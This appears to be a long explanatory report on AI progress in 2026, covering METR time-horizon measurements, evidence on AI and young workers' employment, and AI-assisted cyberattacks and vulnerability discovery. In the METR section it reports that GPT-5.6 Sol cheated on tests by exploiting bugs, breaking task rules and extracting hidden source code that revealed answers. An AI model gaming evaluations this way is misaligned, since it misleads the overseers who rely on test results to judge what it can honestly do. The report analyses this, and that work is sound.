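Two people can watch the same models for a year and disagree about whether they have improved. According to Coey, this is because some people judge AI by its best results and others by its worst. The best results keep getting better, but every model so far has made basic mistakes at something. Someone who follows the mathematics results therefore sees much faster progress than someone who collects blunders.

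A collection of AI mistakes can mislead people even when every mistake is real. Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 simple tasks and its successor fails 10. Anyone who searches hard enough will find a ridiculous mistake by either model, and may conclude that nothing has changed, because the examples don't show that the failure rate fell from 10% to 1%.

Coey thinks the best result matters more when one success is enough and checking is easy, as with a proof or a new material. If a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of 100, then 300 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one proof, and a computer can discard the failures. The worst result matters more when a single failure can do terrible harm, as in Coey's example of a chatbot that drives a user into psychosis. If that happened in one conversation in a million, a service with 100 million conversations a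 day would harm 100 people daily, however good its other answers were.

Some risks depend on both a system's strengths and its weaknesses. A self-driving car needs better senses than a human driver, but it also has to avoid mistakes that no human driver would make. Coey worries most about combinations such as a system that explains biological weapons well but judges people's intentions badly.

Judging an AI system by its worst result is a cautious way to decide whether to release it, but anyone who uses the same test to decide when to prepare for more capable AI risks preparing too late. By the time a very uneven system's weakest ability reaches human level, its other abilities will be far above that level.

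### What a time horizon measures

Instead of the best or the worst result, METR's time horizon uses a fixed success rate. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and the basic method has stayed much the same:

1. Skilled people, usually with several years' experience, attempt each task. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean, which a few very slow attempts affect less than they would an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
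2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a computer scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ). Here t is the time a person needs, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. When t equals h, p is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80 per cent.

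A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for 12 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
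| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The threshold can change which model looks better. Opus 4.6's horizon is almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 50 per cent but shorter at 80 per cent, although the intervals are so wide that either difference could be due to chance.

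The required success rate also changes how impressive a single model looks. If Mythos Preview's fitted curve held up to 99 per cent, its horizon at that success rate would be about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent figure, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Still, the calculation shows how a model known for day-long projects can need supervision on small jobs. A 50 per cent success rate may be good enough for a programmer who can test the result and try again, but even 99 per cent would be too low for a hospital that sends out letters without checking them.

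All the models in the table are now old. METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment et al.) provides new measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

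The same update found that models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor wasn't surprised by the weakness on open-ended work, but welcomed METR's attempt to measure it.

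### How far to trust the horizons

The exact figures are less certain than the trend. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

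Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The model could do most of the tasks in the test, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains that this makes it very hard to tell strong models apart. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is one reason the November update needed longer tasks.

The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would be multiplied or divided by 2.3. METR also averages only successful attempts. If four people finish a task in two hours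 and a fifth gives up after six, the task is probably harder than the two-hour average suggests. Accounting for such failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

Cheating creates a larger problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and broke task rules more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Metavert reports that the 50 per cent horizon would be about 11 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest is the most relevant to an employer who wants honest work, but a model that cheats on a task may still be able to do it properly.

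People often read far more into the chart than METR does. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing it online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR points out that its tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people timed on these tasks also knew little about each project beforehand, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new freelancer than for an employee who knows the code and the customers.

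The gap between tests and real work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated METR horizons for newer models from Epoch's capabilities index and compared them with data from inside AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September, Naam's method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes on OpenAI's real work.

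That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam's horizons are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, and researchers sometimes delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible. If 15 per cent of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, which could reduce its measured 80 per cent horizon to minutes. Impossible tasks affect the 50 per cent horizon less. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50 per cent horizon on the company's own research was probably a little over two hours. That is still far less than the working week reported for METR's tests.

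### Better than people at 80 per cent of things

Suppose that an AI system outperforms people in 80 out of 100 domains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people across a wide range of domains. The system in this example may already meet that definition, but it fails a stricter one used in some expert surveys, which requires machines to outperform people at every task.

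Agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle how much work remains, because the number 80 depends on how someone drew up the list. If the list has ten entries for kinds of programming and one for looking after children, a system that is good at programming will look nearly general. Merging the programming entries would lower its score even though the system hadn't changed.

The share of domains in which a system is good enough also differs greatly from the share of jobs it can do alone. If every job required ability in ten domains, spread at random, a system that was good enough in 80 per cent of domains could do only 11 per cent of jobs alone. At 95 per cent, it could do 60 per cent. Real jobs aren't random mixtures, but the example shows why a system with only a few weaknesses left might seem far from replacing anyone.

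Mollick discusses a drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI's abilities expand until even its relative weaknesses exceed human level. Mollick thinks AI could instead become superhuman at many things without ever being able to do everything people do. He names memory as a weakness that had hardly improved by late 2025, even as reading, mathematics and reasoning advanced quickly.

Both outcomes are compatible with a score of 80 per cent. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions from the same data. Mollick advises watching the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks, because an advance in a weak ability can make many existing strengths useful at once.

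## Jobs: little overall loss, and a dispute over young workers

If AI's remaining weaknesses keep it from doing whole jobs, employers should still need people for most of them. US figures are so far consistent with that. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Most economists who have looked for large overall job losses from AI have not found them. They disagree about people in their early twenties, who have lost ground in the occupations where AI can do the most.

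### How economists look for an effect

A national unemployment rate can't reveal how much AI contributed to it, because interest rates, immigration and much else change at the same time. Economists therefore compare occupations in which AI could do a lot of the work with occupations in which it could do little. For this they need an exposure score for each occupation. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) uses scores from Anthropic, which work roughly like this:

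1. A US government database, O*NET, breaks each occupation into tasks. A copywriter, for example, edits marketing text.
2. A task scores higher if AI could in theory do most of it, if it appears in data on actual AI use, and if users hand it over to the AI instead of working on it together.
3. The average of the task scores, with more weight on tasks that take more time, is the occupation's exposure, from 0 to 1.

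If a copywriter spends 60 per cent of her time on drafting that scores 0.7, and the rest in client meetings that score 0, her occupation scores 0.42 for exposure. Fewer than 10 per cent of US workers are in occupations that score 0.4 or more, and 40 per cent are in occupations that score 0.

Other exposure scores are based on ratings of what a language model could do rather than on actual use. Neither kind of score predicts job loss, because a programmer gets the same score whether AI replaces them or doubles their output.

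Economists then need data on what happened to the workers, and each source has a different weakness.

| Data | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Millions of workers, every month | Cover only the payroll company's clients |
| Household surveys | Cover the whole population, including people without jobs | Few young people in any one occupation |
| Job advertisements | React early when employers want fewer staff | An advertisement is not a hire |
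| Surveys linked to official pay records | Show who actually uses AI | Rare and slow to produce |

None of these sources can establish a cause without a good comparison group. Suppose employment grows by 2 per cent in exposed occupations and by 7 per cent in the others. The 5-point difference measures AI's effect only if both groups would have grown equally without AI. Economists can partly test this by looking at earlier years. If the gap was already opening before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, something else must have started it.

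### The 19 per cent gap

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI.

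Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment at the firms they studied grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The researchers say that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

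The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a decline of 13 per cent. That figure isn't comparable with the new one because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15 per cent at the time, so it widened by 4 points in about a year.

A gap this large hardly affects total employment because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed fifths. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be only about 1 per cent of employment at these firms.

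The firms mostly hired fewer new people rather than dismissing their young staff. Departures fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed occupations as among those in the least exposed. Base pay has changed little by comparison, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The study's most direct evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as automating, where the user hands over a task, or assisting, where the user works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 per cent lower in occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher. More assisting use was not significantly associated with employment in that age group, but was associated with about 2 per cent higher employment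 among workers aged 41 to 49.

One possible reason is that language models are best at written knowledge, such as what is in textbooks and manuals. Most of what new graduates know about the work is of this kind. Their older colleagues have also learned things on the job, such as what a particular client wants.

### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, not as proof that AI caused the decline. The table shows how far employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by June 2026, and how the estimate changes when the researchers account for other differences between occupations.

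| Allowing for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

US interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Millet (2026), in a working paper for the Economic Innovation Group, found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked that March and April and then fell sharply. They attribute the later fall in employment to this hiring slowdown, since people kept leaving and firms stopped replacing them.

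Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for that sensitivity barely changes their estimate. But their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. They acknowledge that it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work, so interest rates may still be part of the explanation.

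The slump in the technology sector is easier to dismiss as an explanation. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could have hurt young programmers even without AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find essentially the same result when they leave out computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller one when they leave out technology firms. These findings also weaken the case for blaming a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive for companies.

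The evidence on remote work is less clear. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners who would rarely meet the colleagues they need to learn from. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment becomes much weaker once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used different data, drawn from online professional profiles and job advertisements.

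Adjusting for education cuts the gap by about half, more than any other adjustment. If pandemic school closures left recent graduates less prepared, AI may explain less of the gap. But if AI is good at exactly what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. These possibilities are hard to separate in the data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates.

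The timing also supports both sides. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss, which had occurred by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years, even after interest rates fell.

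But a hiring slowdown can keep reducing employment for years. Suppose a firm has 100 junior staff, loses 30 per cent of them each year and hires 30 new ones. If it permanently cuts hiring to 25, it will have 95 juniors after one year, 91.5 after two and about 87 after four. A gap can therefore widen even if its cause doesn't get stronger. Something must still have kept hiring low, though, and high interest rates become a less convincing explanation the longer ago they peaked.

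### Whether the gap exists outside the payroll data

ADP's clients may not represent the country, since the sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations. It also can't show whether young people who would once have joined these firms found similar work elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the ADP data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind those in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in the survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

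The two sources agree much more closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The problem therefore looks real for would-be analysts and programmers, but the evidence doesn't support applying the 19 per cent figure to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

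The Budget Lab at Yale instead tracks how the workforce is spread across occupations. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the shares of workers in vulnerable occupations should shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, written by the lab's researchers, describes broad stability over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports a later update with much the same result. AI use had no connection with changes in employment or unemployment, and workers were changing occupations at a pace similar to that in the early years of computers and the internet.

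This is good evidence against mass displacement, but such a broad measure could easily miss a fall in employment among young workers. If the missing young workers amount to about 1 per cent of total employment, their absence would hardly change the mix of occupations.

The New York Fed economists looked at job advertisements, which should show a fall in hiring more directly. They found advertisements for exposed occupations had declined relative to others, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release, did not speed up afterwards and levelled off after 2023. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior roles followed broadly similar trends. They conclude that AI may have contributed to the hiring slowdown but is not its main cause.

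The similar trends in advertisements for junior and senior roles are hard to reconcile with the ADP results. Advertisements may have become a worse guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more jobs they are less committed to filling. A firm could also advertise a junior job and give it to someone with five years' experience. Neither explanation accounts for a decline that started before ChatGPT.

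### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in an occupation, so comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't should be more informative. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) made this comparison in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

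Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' pay and hours had changed no differently from those of similar colleagues who didn't use chatbots. The estimates centre on zero and rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI was declining in Denmark too, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut their young staff more than other firms. If companies were replacing junior staff with chatbots, the decline should have been concentrated in the firms that encouraged their use.

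The survey also weakens an argument Iscenko and Millet make against blaming AI, that even in late 2025 only 12 per cent of large US businesses reported using it. Such figures may miss a lot of informal use. At Danish workplaces that neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used them for work anyway.

The Danish results have two limits. The records end in December 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot and agents could not yet do a day's programming. Comparing firms can also miss AI's effects on those that don't use it. Such a firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year, or because a rival that uses AI has taken its customers.

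ADP's data don't identify firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't repeat the Danish comparison and instead compared US states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the most use, and the fall was smallest in the states with the least. This pattern is consistent with AI reducing employment, but the states that use Claude heavily may just have many technology and finance jobs.

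### What the latest studies add

Several studies from autumn 2026 cover the period in which agents became common, and they still disagree. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, Cleveland Fed, 9 November 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs faster. This agrees with the ADP finding that the problem is in hiring.

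Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had reached a different conclusion in July. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his finding that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, compared with other workers. McCrory measured exposure to AI by use of one company's model, while Kaymak measured it by what AI can do. An average over all ages could also hide a problem that mostly affects the young.

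Unemployment rates by occupation also leave out graduates who have never had a job, because surveys assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. If firms have mainly stopped hiring beginners, McCrory's comparison would miss many of the people affected. The Dallas Fed found in January that employment of young people in exposed occupations was lower mostly because fewer people were moving straight into work from outside the workforce, as new graduates do.

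Studies of graduates should avoid this problem, but their results also differ. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June to August 2026, when many new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

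A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), compared graduates by subject instead. For those from the most exposed subjects, initial employment was 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13 per cent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Both results could be right, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, and losses in a few subjects can be too small to show in an average over all graduates. If so, the main harm to young people may be worse first jobs, which the unemployment rate measures poorly.

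Economists in the Federal Reserve system seem to be moving towards the view that AI plays a modest role in the labor market. In January the Dallas Fed saw only a slight effect on overall unemployment. In September its economist Tucker Smith wrote in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (2026) that AI appears to have reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in the Richmond Fed brief *Aggregate or Structural?*, call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor in the falling chance that an unemployed person finds work. Workers in less exposed occupations account for about half of that fall since mid-2023, so AI is unlikely to explain all of it.

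### Amodei's prediction of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment

In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Lichtenberg recounts that Amodei softened the message in May 2026, suggesting that people would do the part of each job that AI couldn't. A month later Amodei warned that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. McCrory, by contrast, doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027.

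Unemployment has fallen so far, but partly because the labour force has shrunk. It lost a million people in a year, according to Rainey (2026), *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. If the same share of the population had been in the labour force as a year earlier, and none of the additional people had found work, unemployment would have been about 5.0 per cent.

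Even that is only half of Amodei's lower figure, and there is little sign that AI drove these people out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the share of people in the labour force has hardly changed since January. The number of people outside it who want a job fell by 547,000 in November. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was 2.4 per cent, down from 2.9 per cent a year earlier, though this figure excludes most of the people in the canaries study.

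With today's labour force, 10 per cent unemployment would mean about 17 million people out of work, 10 million more than now. To reach that level by May 2030, the number would have to rise by about 240,000 every month. Reaching 20 per cent would require a rise of about 650,000 a month. The lower rate has a precedent, since US unemployment rose from 5 to 10 per cent in less than two years after December 2007. But that happened during a severe financial crisis, and over the past year the number of unemployed people fell by 900,000.

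Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would probably not raise unemployment as much as predicted. If the ADP shares held for the whole country, workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations would make up less than 6 per cent of employment. If half of them lost their jobs and found nothing else, unemployment would rise to about 7 per cent. This estimate is rough because many entry-level workers are older than 25, but it suggests that the prediction would come true only if AI also displaced many experienced workers. The ADP data up to June show no sign of that.

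### Why gaps protect jobs, and for how long

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that radiologists are now in greater demand, even though the US regulator has cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with a patient's history, judge how urgent a case is and take responsibility for the report. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* that most jobs are similar bundles of tasks that have to be done together.

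McCrory gives a similar reason for the calm labour market. He calls AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged" and says there is no occupation in O*NET for which Claude handles every task. People still have to direct the system and catch its errors, and those who know the field do this better. Danish workers also adapted, with 85 per cent of those who used chatbots saying they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

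But a gap in AI's abilities preserves only the work that AI can't do, which may not be enough to employ everyone who used to do the job. Suppose a translation agency has ten translators and AI takes over half of their work, so that each can handle twice as much text. If lower prices double the number of orders, the agency still needs all ten. If orders rise by only half, it needs seven or eight. Once AI does 90 per cent of the work, orders would have to grow tenfold to keep all ten translators employed, and once AI does all of it, the agency needs no translators, however many orders it gets.

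The same unevenness can therefore help one worker and replace another. If AI drafts contracts well but can't tell when a draft will cause trouble, a senior lawyer becomes more productive, while the firm has less reason to hire a trainee to write drafts. This would explain why young workers lost ground in the ADP data and their older colleagues did not. It would also leave fewer experienced lawyers to check AI's work later, because fewer trainees would get the chance to gain that experience.

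This protection could end suddenly, since a firm may be able to hand a whole job to AI once AI is good enough at the step it does worst. Such a change would be hard to predict from past employment figures. The ADP data end in June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, and firms take time to reorganise around a new model.

Unemployment could also rise much faster if firms turned to layoffs instead of only cutting hiring. A firm that only stops hiring shrinks no faster than its people leave, whereas layoffs can remove a department in a month. Departures have fallen since 2022 in the ADP data, so most firms have not turned to layoffs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California unemployment insurance claims that college-educated workers in exposed jobs are being laid off at higher rates.

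## Security: cyberattacks and biological weapons

Governments and companies record cyberattacks, but they disagree about how much AI contributes to them. There is no similar record for biological weapons, so researchers have to estimate the danger from tests of what AI helps people do.

### More attacks since September

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining software meant for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

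AI agents could increase the harm from cyberattacks without using any new techniques, because they could let criminals check many more targets. Suppose a criminal needs two days to check an organisation for careless mistakes, and one organisation in 50 has made a serious one. In 100 days he would check 50 organisations and find about one victim. If agents let him check 5,000 in that time, he would find about 100.

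The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that a Trump administration executive order directs the agency to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title doesn't mean that the attackers' AI is smarter than people. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI gives no number of incidents.

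Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring, the regulator received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total can't show how many. It may also overstate the number of attacks, since one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

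It is less clear how much total attacks have risen in Britain. In early November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in the coming months. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with newly found software flaws. The later statement about a marked rise concerns only AI-assisted attacks, which can increase because gangs switch to AI, even if they attack no more often than before.

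### Twice as many known flaws

Researchers who find a security flaw usually register it in a public catalogue, where it gets a number. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker counted slightly fewer, and 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the firm is seeing. According to the statistics site Zero Day Clock, another cause is that more organisations may now issue the numbers.

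Finding more software flaws does not necessarily lead to more harm. The flaws already exist, and no one can repair them until someone finds them. Attackers also exploit only a small share of flaws, which VulnCheck says has stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

But even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, the number rises as more flaws are found. If the share is 1.4 per cent in both years, attackers exploited about 670 of the flaws from 2025 and will exploit about 1,400 of those found in 2026 so far. Google's researchers also found an increase, though their figures are much lower. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two thirds in the monthly rate.

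The counts differ because organisations have different rules about what to include. Zero Day Clock combines several catalogues and lists 674 exploited flaws for the same eight months, almost five times Google's figure. It advises against dividing exploited flaws by published ones. The change in who may issue numbers inflated only the published total, and a catalogue dates an exploited flaw by when it was listed, which may be long after the first attack. Attackers have also had little time to use the flaws published this autumn, so the share for 2026 could still rise.

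Flaws that AI found don't seem especially useful to attackers so far. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack. That was before the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported. Flaw statistics are also a poor guide to that rise, because the NCSC's examples include forgotten keys and unprotected entry points, which are mistakes by individual organisations and don't appear in a catalogue of software flaws.

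### Quick to find, slow to repair

A software flaw is most dangerous between its discovery and when users install a patch. Google's researchers say attackers are getting better at using AI to exploit flaws that software makers have already patched. Publishing a patch draws attention to the flaw, and users who haven't installed it are still exposed.

Software flaws often have no fix available. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source developers use its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes figures on what happens to them. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) with a later count from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security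 Issues* (2026).

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI, 2 November | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed, 2 November | 217 |
| Confirmed as fixed, 30 November | 629 |

By the end of November, maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the earlier figures damning. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of possible flaws grew by 11,813 and the number of fixes by 15.

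That comparison is harsher than the evidence supports. Nobody had reviewed most of the 37,966 possible flaws, so maintainers could hardly have fixed them. Anthropic also updates its list infrequently and in batches, and the jump from 217 to 629 in four weeks suggests the earlier figure was out of date. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the list leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

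VulnCheck has a stronger point about the burden on maintainers. Many are volunteers, and every false alarm takes time they could have spent on a real repair. In October Anthropic introduced a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws, and have yet to assess the other nine.

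Security flaws can be repaired quickly when one organisation owns the software and can pay people to fix it. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Some open-source projects also make repairs quickly. Horne said the Linux kernel project had repaired over a thousand flaws in a single month. AI has made it easy for everyone to find flaws, but smaller projects still lack people to judge the reports and test the repairs.

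In January 2027, Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws. Such deadlines push maintainers to act, but they put users at risk if details come out before a fix is ready. Once it is ready, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems, according to The Record.

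### An unaided break-in

The attacks the NCSC describes used fairly ordinary tools. The strongest models can do much more, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found when it built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Earlier simulated networks contained a weak point for the model to find, but Zero Energy did not. Its builders also followed many practices that security experts recommend.

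In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. The table uses figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
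| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months on the network and expected it to withstand attack for much longer. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability.

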